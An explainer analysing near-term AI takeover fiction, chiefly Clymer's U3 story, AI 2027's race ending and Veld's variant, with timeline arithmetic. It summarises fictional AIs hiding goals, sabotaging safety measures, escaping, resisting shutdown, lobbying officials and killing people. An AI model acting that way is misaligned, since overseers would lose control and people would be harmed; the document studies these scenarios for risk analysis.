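# Two-Year AI Takeover Stories: The U3 Story of 2025 and Similar Fiction

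## What a near-term takeover story is

In a takeover story, AI systems with goals people did not intend end up making the decisions that determine the future. In 2024 and 2025, several people who work on AI risk published such stories online, with plots that start soon after publication and end within a few years. The best known story spanning about two years is Joshua Clymer's, about a model called U3. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a longer story about a race between the United States and China.

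The definition is slightly reworded from Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021). It depends on who makes the decisions, so a takeover can happen without anyone dying. In one scenario they discuss, people survive while machines run the companies, the police and the supply chains, and human choices gradually stop mattering. A story in which a dictator seizes power with an obedient AI doesn't count, because the AI does what its owner intended.

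A near-term setting requires the author to fit changes that would ordinarily take decades into months or a few years. This is called timeline compression.

### Forecasts, scenario sets and science fiction

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event that somebody can later check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a typical example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of the 69-year gap comes from what the question asked. This is a common problem with forecasts, but they still give people a specific number to dispute.

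A takeover story usually doesn't include a probability. The author follows one path event by event, and may find it worth writing even if they give the whole sequence a one-in-twenty chance. *AI 2027* is partly a story and partly a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, called it a "scenario forecast" on the Lawfare podcast. He said it described the future the team thought most likely, though he expected the real one to differ in many ways.

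Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers should read even proper forecasts more like scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends preparing for advanced AI in the same way. That is a decent reason to write takeover stories, and to write more than one, since a planner who prepares for a single plot may be unprepared if events unfold differently.

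A scenario set presents several futures side by side, which draws the reader's attention to the point where they diverge. In one branch of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a self-improving system gains such a lead that nobody can oppose it. In another, something external, such as a treaty, halts the leading systems before any of them gets that far. *AI 2027* has two endings, so it is a small scenario set, and Kokotajlo said that with unlimited time the team would have written a whole range of scenarios.

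The line between these stories and ordinary science fiction is harder to draw, and depends more on purpose than on form. Eli Lifland, another member of the *AI 2027* team, explained the team's purpose in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He said that a concrete scenario gives critics specific claims to dispute, helps people who already agree decide what to work on, and feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. A novel doesn't have to do any of this, but it can use the same craft. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, rewrote the *AI 2027* material to make it engaging. Novelists also sometimes get things right. Pimpale recalls in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before they existed, because he knew from the physics of his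 time how much energy radium held.

### How a model comes to have the wrong goals

The AI systems in these stories are neural networks, which are very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in a piece of text with the next word hidden and compares the model's guess with the real word. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the guess, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

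In a later stage, called post-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or answering questions. People or automatic checks score each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), described the most straightforward route to very powerful AI as training one network on many kinds of difficult task with human feedback. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements now come increasingly from post-training.

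A trained model's weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files needs only computers to run the model. Theft of the weights is therefore a standard plot device, and a standard worry outside fiction. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on AI and national security, claims that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if someone else stole the weights of a human-level system.

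Nowhere in this process does anyone write a goal into the model. Scores go in, and a pattern of behaviour comes out. When researchers speak of a model's goal they mean, roughly, the result that its behaviour keeps steering towards, and a model is misaligned when that result differs from the one its developers meant to instil. Clarke and Martin describe two ways this can come about:

- The scoring is wrong. Developers who reward a policing system for fewer reported crimes may get one that suppresses the reports. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure.
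- The scoring is fine, but the model picks up some other goal that happened to earn good scores along the way, such as gaining influence. This is an inner alignment failure. Evolution offers a parallel: it selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans turned out to care about a great many other things.

An inner failure is harder for testers to catch, because a capable model with the wrong goal has good reason to behave well for as long as its developers can still change it or switch it off. People disagree about how well developers can steer a model's goals today. Steven Adler, who has worked in AI safety and security for nearly a decade, compares AI companies' methods for aiming a system at chosen goals to alchemy. He makes the comparison in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

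The remaining ingredient is AI that does AI research. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to want it, because much of the work is writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and copies of a model can do that around the clock. But it also creates a feedback loop, in which AI helps build AI that is better at AI research. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Its successor would be better still at designing machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

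His argument establishes that there is a loop, but not how fast it runs. One measure of its speed is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of ten, a year's progress takes about five weeks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which Aschenbrenner estimated at about a year. Sarma and colleagues do not endorse any such figure, but they say the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability is how much AI accelerates AI research.

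### Sorting the scenarios: speed, number and alignment

By 2021 there were so many AI takeover scenarios that Clarke and Martin found it hard to see how they differed. They compared seven prominent ones and concluded that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, meaning whether AI ability jumps over a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, meaning which wrong goals the systems pursue and whether the fault lies in how they were scored or in what they learned during training.

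| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems | Origin of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | One | Either |
| Flash economy | Several systems take over production within months and divide up the world | Fast | Many | Scoring |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Machines pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and control drifts away | Slow | Many | Scoring |
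| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Systems make the world look good to human judges instead of making it good | Slow | Many | Scoring |
| Production Web | Automated industry maximises output at people's expense | Slow | Many | Scoring |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Influence-seeking systems behave well until a crisis lets them break away | Slow | Many | Picked up in training |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | One system among many out-invests the others and then defeats them | Slow | One | Either |

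The two-year stories are closest to the top row, though whether they count as fast depends on the definition. In their 2021 classification, Clarke and Martin call a takeover fast if ability leaps ahead of the trend, even if the leap takes several months. Pimpale calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours to weeks and slow if it lasts months to years, so a two-year story is fast under the 2021 classification but slow under Pimpale's.

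Pimpale explains that the older "brain in a box" story imagined a hand-written program that could improve itself without lengthy training. Today's models need long training runs, so extrapolating from them gives a timeline of at least months. The two-year story revises the older one to account for these training runs.

The two-year stories end with one system in charge, although they get there in different ways. In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the American and Chinese systems strike a deal and build a joint successor. The stories need to be least specific about alignment. Clarke and Martin doubt that the origin of the wrong goal would matter much in practice once a system can overpower everyone. They seem right for the purposes of a plot, which depends on the goal being wrong and the developers finding out too late.

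When Clarke and Martin were writing, specialists did not treat the fast, single-system takeover as the default. Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. On average, respondents gave 16% to a brain-in-a-box takeover, 18% and 16% to the two parts of *What failure looks like*, 26% to war and misuse, and the rest to other causes. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

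### Singleton, multipolar outcome, decisive strategic advantage

Most of the vocabulary for how such stories end comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

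The word "singleton" is therefore neutral. Bostrom thought a good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that a divided world can't. He worried that nothing outside a bad one could correct it, because it would have no neighbours. When a single country ruins itself, by contrast, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and reformers have a better example to look at.

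In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several powers or AI systems stay strong enough to check one another. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, describes it as an outcome in which no single agent takes over the world. Such an outcome is not necessarily safe for humans. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom compares it to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AI systems as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to pick the winning side. He also observes that competition among many modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

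A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all others combined. Bostrom described it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Pimpale's historical example is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. The American advantage may not have been decisive, because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might also have survived the loss of a few cities.

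The Eisenhower episode also raises the question of whether having such an advantage includes being willing to use it. Bostrom treats the two as separate. Pimpale combines them, arguing that an option its holder would never take hardly counts as an advantage. The distinction disappears for a fictional AI without scruples, which is one reason these plots move faster than the Cold War did.

Policy writers now apply the term to AI directly. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder of a superintelligent system could use its advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as research questions how intelligent a system would have to be to provide this advantage, and whether other countries could still retaliate. The advantage is one means of creating a singleton, but a singleton could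 also form without it, for example as a world republic founded by treaty.

### What the author has to explain

Anyone who writes a two-year takeover story needs to answer three questions. The first is how the takeover happens so fast, and the usual answer is a high research multiplier followed by rapid progress in other technologies.

A takeover story may also need to explain why nobody stops the AI. A plot that lasts a weekend can skip this because people have no time to act, but one that lasts twenty years has to show why companies and governments carried on while the evidence piled up. Two years is an awkward length because it leaves time for hearings, emergency meetings and a warning shot (a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that alerts the public or government), though perhaps not for a treaty. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an intelligence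 explosion would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than the one human institutions are designed for, which gives authors part of an explanation.

The last question is why only one system wins, and answering the first question can make it harder to answer. Pimpale points out that in a takeoff of months or years, several projects may be taking off at the same time, all improving quickly and none far ahead. An author who slows the takeoff to make it believable also gives competitors time to keep up.

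## The U3 story and four others to compare with it

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) came out early that year and begins at about the same time. U3 controls the world by around early 2027. Clymer also told the story in a thread on X. In the podcast interview *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, Daniel Faggella introduces Clymer as a safety researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Clymer previously worked at METR, which measures what AI models can do. According to Faggella, his main interest is which institutions might break first under pressure from advanced AI, and the interview covers intelligence agencies, the military and AI companies.

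SUNY New Paltz's *02.10.25* (2025), a university reading list for the week of 10 February, includes the story as a 52-minute read, so the date of 24 May 2025 given in an online bibliography is too late. An unsigned note on the list describes the story as a researcher's idea of the worst case, unlikely but "not pure fantasy either". That is the list-maker's judgement, and Clymer may think the story more or less likely.

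The plot details below come from an AI-generated abstract in that bibliography, not from the story itself. It gives the order of events but no dates between the beginning and the end, and it includes little about why each step succeeds.

### What happens in the U3 story

The story opens with AI models that can operate a computer. They get better quickly, and their developer trains a much more powerful successor, U3, in a loop where the system keeps improving itself. U3 soon automates the company's research and development. Some people worry that it may be misaligned, and nobody can understand its internal reasoning, but hardly anyone acts on the worry because the company and its country are both racing rivals.

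U3 has developed its own goals, which it hides by acting cooperative. After it becomes superintelligent, it quietly takes control of its developer's computer systems, sabotages the safety measures and spreads around the world. Some copies end up in rival countries, and others on networks that no one controls.

Next, U3 sets off a conventional war between major powers, and then a pandemic that causes societies everywhere to collapse. It has already prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human helpers, so it grows faster than what remains of the world's governments. The few survivors end up confined in surroundings that U3 manages.

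The war and the pandemic also save time. An AI that tried to outgrow the world's governments economically would need an enormous number of factories, which take years to build. U3 needs far fewer because the disasters shrink its opponents enough for its hidden bases to outgrow them. But more things have to go right. U3 has to conceal its goals, copies, bases and recruits, and an investigator who found one of them might well look for the others.

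### An earlier story that takes one year

Gabriel Mukobi's "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" covers an even shorter span. It appeared in December 2023, and Mukobi reposted it in February 2024. The whole story is a conversation in Washington at the start of 2025, in which Doctor Browning briefs Director Yarden on what went wrong over the previous year. Yarden heads a federal institute, about a week old, for defence against superintelligence.

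Browning's account starts in January 2024, when OpenAI and then Google DeepMind discover how to train language models to pursue any goal that a developer can express as a number to increase. For a few months the results are mostly commercial ones, such as better advertising and personal assistants. In June, safety staff at OpenAI lose an internal fight over a plan to automate AI research, and many of them resign. Hackers steal an early model in July, which brings more developers into the race. DeepMind has automated about half of its research by August, and by December it is progressing dozens of times faster than its human staff could alone.

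On 26 December, DeepMind announces that its most advanced model has escaped. The model calls itself ALICE. Within days there are reports of large frauds, strange threats and attacks on public infrastructure, and riots follow. The briefing breaks off when the White House rings to say that "she" has called the president with demands.

"Scale" in the title means giving the same kind of model more data and computing power. In the story, this takes the companies as far as automated research. The automated researchers then seem to have found something better, because Browning believes ALICE is no longer quite the same kind of model.

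ALICE hasn't taken over the world when the story ends. Browning thinks it is probably smarter than every person who ever lived, but it still needs more computers, money and materials. Getting these takes time, and powerful institutions guard many of them, so Browning suggests that ALICE may want to trade. The story's one year covers an escape and a threat. If the takeover took another year, Mukobi's story would be as long as Clymer's.

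Browning doesn't know all of ALICE's motives either, so Mukobi doesn't have to explain where its goals came from. Safety researchers in the story worry that training a model to maximise a number will bring back old problems, but nobody traces ALICE's behaviour to a particular fault.

In an introductory note, Mukobi called the story hasty speculative fiction, said that most of its guesses would probably turn out wrong, and added that writing it had helped in imagining what a very short timeline would require. In the discussion that followed, Mukobi guessed that the same events would more likely take about three years. Nothing like ALICE had appeared by the end of January 2025.

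### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about two months after the U3 story, and was a much bigger project. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which discusses it, gives its length as 71 pages. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland, the top-ranked forecaster on a RAND forecasting platform, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander.

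Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They found the race ending most plausible. They wrote the other ending afterwards, from the same branching point, to show how humans might stay in control.

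The story begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands. A fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on models that speed up AI research, which it names Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, obtains a stolen copy of Agent-2. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer in AI research. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

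Kokotajlo and colleagues are unusually specific about how the goals go wrong. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, although it tends to flatter people. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training could check, but it isn't working against anyone. Both shortcomings come from training that mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and often can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. After much more of this training, Agent-4 wants, roughly, to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It also understands that OpenBrain wants something else, and it is willing to scheme. Both faults that Clarke and Martin describe appear here, since the scoring rewards convincing answers and the model develops a drive for influence during training.

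OpenBrain's safety researchers notice, and their evidence leaks to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem.

Agent-4 never breaks out of its datacentre, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as OpenBrain trusts it, it gets to design the next model, and it designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then becomes so useful that most people with access to it, including senior officials, talk to it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to make it able to persuade anyone of anything, because they weren't sure that even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person. Agent-5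 gets its way through ordinary office politics and lobbying, and they argue that the plot would still work if it were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. The idea that ordinary politics could be enough may be the most useful one in the story, since it removes the need for a dramatic escape. By the end of December 2027, humans have probably lost their last chance to stay in control.

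The story continues for another two and a half years. In 2028, Agent-5 runs a booming economy and quickly builds robot factories. It reaches an understanding with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, and in 2029 the two AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1. The public believes the new system will look after both countries. By now most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and to most people the alignment problem appears solved.

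Consensus-1 waits because each increase in its power makes success more certain. By mid-2030 its factories have surrounded the areas where people live, and it kills everyone because they are in its way. In the epilogue, human-like creatures the AI has engineered sit in offices all day, reading about its work and approving of everything. This satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, presumably left over from training that rewarded it for pleasing people.

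Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026. In their scenario, AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task during 2027. They thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Their single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later.

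### One AI or several

*AI 2027* has a single winner only because two AIs agree to merge. Yudkowsky and Soares left that complication out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* Their book includes a story about Sable, an AI smarter than any other in the story. They explain this choice in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, an answer to a reader's question on the book's website.

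One reason is that they find it realistic. AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go, and ChatGPT both had practically no equal when they appeared. They accept that other developers had similar systems at the time, but argue that a small difference between systems can produce a very large difference in effect.

Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks by 2% each generation and dies out. At 1.02, it grows by 2% each generation. After a hundred generations, the first reaction is at about 13% of its original size and the second at about seven times its original size. Yudkowsky and Soares think chimpanzee and human brains differ in a comparable way, because the organs are similar but only the human brain led to a technological civilisation. Their best guess is that at least one such threshold separates today's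 models from an AI that can develop its own technologies.

The ChatGPT example supports only part of this. OpenAI was first, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that competitors later caught up. Sable would be alone when it matters only if the first AI to cross the boundary did something decisive before the next one arrived, and being first doesn't guarantee that.

The other reason is that a story with one AI is easier to write. A story in which several companies advance at the same pace would need a lot of detail about factions of AIs and their internal politics, which Yudkowsky and Soares expected to distract readers. They also thought this detail would hardly change the later plot, because people lose out whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

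Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is the kind of story that they avoided. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, about 6,000 words long, and the AI Futures Project published both. Veld wrote it early that year as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the events.

Veld made two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and the AIs' powers of manipulation more important. The dates stay the same because changing too much at once would have made it hard to tell which change caused what. Veld expects much the same story could happen in 2030 or 2035, since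 the story depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when it starts.

The scenario begins in January 2027. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph switch their models to "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, which works better but which people can't read. Elaris keeps using readable text for longer because its engineers find it harder to catch bad behaviour in neuralese. Then a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the records that the model knew about the risk and told nobody.

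The deaths are a warning shot, and NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned, partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. OpenBrain continues as before, and by September its Agent-4 is plotting against it, as in *AI 2027*.

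When evidence against Agent-4 leaks in October, the government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 is more capable and casts enough doubt on the results to leave human experts uncertain. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then China has a stolen copy, and Agent-4 escapes from China and offers its services to governments around the world. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model together become strong enough to threaten a catastrophe, though they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%. In December the two AIs and Elara-3 agree to divide up the universe.

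In comments published with the AI Futures Project scenario, Kokotajlo called this sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He also conceded that Veld had corrected a flaw in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" once people decide to shut it down.

### The stories side by side

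In every story except Sable's, somebody inside the company sees trouble coming. The people who worry about U3 don't get a proper hearing. Mukobi's safety researchers lose a power struggle and resign, and those at OpenBrain lose a vote that two members could have reversed by changing sides. Only Veld's get the shutdown they want, and it comes too late. So these plots depend more on people who keep going despite some evidence of danger than on a danger that nobody can detect.

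In the U3 story and both versions of the Agent-4 story, the evidence is also hard to interpret because people can't follow the AI's reasoning. This makes the decision to keep going more believable, since the worried researchers can point to suspicious signs but can't show that the AI has a plan.

The length of a takeover depends on which event marks its end. In *AI 2027*, people lose control about two and a half years after the story begins, which is close to Clymer's span. Under Clarke and Martin's definition, which depends on who makes the decisions, the takeover might even happen then. But Kokotajlo and colleagues date it to 2030, when Consensus-1 turns on humanity, which makes the story about five years long and the only one that doesn't fit the two-year pattern. The extra time does Consensus-1 very little harm, because it has no rival left and people trust it more each week. U3 is still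 hiding at the comparable stage, and every month of waiting gives people another chance to find it.

| Story | Start | Escape or loss of control | Takeover | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3 story | Early 2025 | U3 secretly controls its developer's systems, then spreads worldwide | About two years after the start | U3, with a few people alive in confinement |
| "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" | January 2024 | ALICE escapes in late December 2024 | Not reached when the story stops in January 2025 | Undecided |
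| *AI 2027*, race ending | Mid-2025 | December 2027, without an escape | Mid-2030, so it does not fit two years | Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs |
| Veld's scenario | January 2027 | Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 | None by force; the AIs make a deal in December 2027 | No single winner |

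## How the stories fit decades into two years

These stories compress the timeline in two stages. In the first, AI speeds up AI research until it produces a system far more capable than any person. In the second, that system uses its intelligence to gain physical power through factories, energy, robots and weapons. In *AI 2027*, the first stage takes nine months, counting from when AI can do all the coding, and the second takes another two and a half years. The U3 story fits both into about two years.

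Mukobi used simple division to explain the first stage to readers of "Scale Was All We Needed, At First". If AI makes research X times faster, work that would take human engineers 20 years takes 20/X years, so at ten times the speed it takes two. Forethought uses the same factor of ten to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. Fitting that century into two years would take a factor of fifty. The hard part is explaining how AI would make research X times faster.

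### Why the last few per cent matter most

Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it in almost no time. People still need the remaining 1 − *f* of the original time, so the new speed, as a multiple of the old one, is

speed = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Mukobi's story follows this formula. In August 2024, DeepMind has automated half of its AI research and progresses twice as fast. The share then climbs to 80%, 90% and beyond, and by December progress is "dozens, maybe hundreds" of times faster than human staff could manage. Mukobi didn't give the share for December, but it can be calculated from the speed using the same formula.

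| Share of the work AI does | Speed | What is left of a 100-week project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 weeks |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 weeks |
| 90% | 10 times | 10 weeks |
| 96% | 25 times | 4 weeks |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 week |
| 99.5% | 200 times | Half a week |

A speedup of "dozens" therefore requires AI to do roughly 96% of the work, and "hundreds" requires well over 99%. Going from 50% to 90% makes research five times faster, while the smaller step from 90% to 99% makes it ten times faster. The speed doubles each time AI halves the work left for people, however little is left. In the 100-week project, removing five of the last ten weeks doubles the speed, just as removing the first fifty did.

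Those last few per cent are probably also the hardest to automate, since a company would hand over the easy work first. *f* is also a share of the time, which can differ a lot from the share of the tasks. If AI does nine tasks out of ten but the tenth took half of everyone's time, research goes only twice as fast.

Nearly all the compression in Mukobi's story must therefore happen shortly before ALICE escapes. A month at double speed produces two months of ordinary progress, and a month at 100 times normal speed produces more than eight years.

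Mukobi also had to account for experiments, which take time to run however quickly someone writes the code. In the story, the leading companies have more computing power by the summer than they know how to use, so they can test many ideas at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume nearly the opposite.

### 300,000 researchers and too few chips

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million human researchers. But algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold, because the copies don't have enough computing power for their experiments. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in March, when OpenBrain gains the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress only quadruples.

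In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind these figures. They guess that an AI like the one in March would make coding about 100 times faster. But the experiments would still have to run, and people would still have to interpret the results and choose what to try next. So Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall speedup at about five times, close to the story's four.

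By the simple formula, a fivefold gain would mean that coding had taken up about 80% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reached the fivefold gain by assuming that a company would reorganise its work once coding took almost no time, for example by giving most of its chips to the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, and stopping hopeless ones early. The formula leaves this out because it treats the rest of the work as fixed.

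For an AI that can do all of the research, they estimated the multiplier in four steps:

1. Replace every researcher with a copy that works 30 times faster. Each copy now has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of its own working time. They guess that this cuts its pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
2. Add 30 times as many copies. They can check designs and watch experiments as they run, but they all share the same chips, so this only triples the speed.
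3. Make every copy as good as the company's best researcher, which multiplies the speed by about 2.5.
4. Allow for the copies having the same blind spots, which roughly halves it.

The result is 26, rounded to 25. So 900 times as much labour, of higher quality, gives about 25 times as much progress.

The evidence for these steps is thin. The 22% comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and then extrapolated from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth. A second method, which multiplied a longer list of separate gains, produced a multiplier of 417, which they set aside as too high. A third started from a survey of five current or former employees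 of AI companies and gave 24. The first and third methods agree, which is mildly reassuring, but they aren't independent because both include the same guess of 2.5 for the quality of the researchers.

These multipliers also cover only progress in algorithms, which means getting better results from the same chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, which doesn't speed up in the same way. They estimate that a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

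### From March to December 2027

*AI 2027* has four milestones between automated coding and superintelligence. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Research multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 (4 in the story) | 4 |
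| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best human researcher's job, faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | None |

The last column adds up to 118 years, which the story covers in nine months. That total is based on having the same number of people and the same chips throughout, so a growing industry would presumably need fewer years.

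Dividing the 19-year gap by the multiplier gives nine months if the multiplier is 25 and four weeks if it is 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during that gap, and the simulation gives a typical time of about three and a half months. The first gap, of four years, takes about as long. The 95-year gap takes only about two months, because by then the multiplier has grown more than the gap has.

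Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years by assuming that it takes about ten years of research to reach an AI as good as a typical researcher at the company, and five more to match the best one. This raises the total from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent researcher as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the typical one, on a logarithmic scale. Reaching that level therefore multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years (15 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is 19 more than it takes to match the best human.

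This makes the answer very sensitive to the inputs. If the step from typical to best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the gap would last about eleven months. The 95-year figure is even less certain, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

The story's timeline also depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 25 from August 2027, the remaining 114 years of work would take about four and a half years, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. That would still be very fast by the standards of technological history, but too slow for a two-year plot.

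Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story. Adding the three typical gaps to March 2027 gives the story's date, December 2027. The median for the whole sequence is later because a gap can be decades longer than typical but not decades shorter. Their 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a disclaimer from December 2025, they said the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

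### Running out of discoveries

A high multiplier speeds up progress only while there is something left to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year with human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching a limit. That would take 18 to 37 days, compared with five to ten years for human researchers.

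Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a great deal of room left for improvement, mainly in what they call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. They guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better at this than the best people, measured by the resulting progress, because they see no levelling off among the best human researchers and no sign that humans are close to the maximum. This is a fair argument against assuming a low limit, but it hardly supports a particular figure.

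Lifland explained to Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, how a newer version of the model accounts for researchers getting better while problems get harder. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste, which raises research effort by *M* powers of ten. The next tenfold gain requires the total research done so far to grow by β powers of ten. If *M* is larger than β, each gain arrives sooner than the one before, and progress accelerates. In a made-up example where β is 1, each gain takes half as long as the last if *M* is 1.3. If *M* is 0.7, each gain takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

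Lifland also admitted a mistake in the original model of the period before March 2027. The team had assumed that if AI doubles the pace of research, progress goes twice as fast as it used to. But people working without AI would slow down as they ran out of easy discoveries, so twice their pace is less than twice the old pace. The calculation for the months after March avoids this mistake because it compares AI with people who face the same problems at the same stage.

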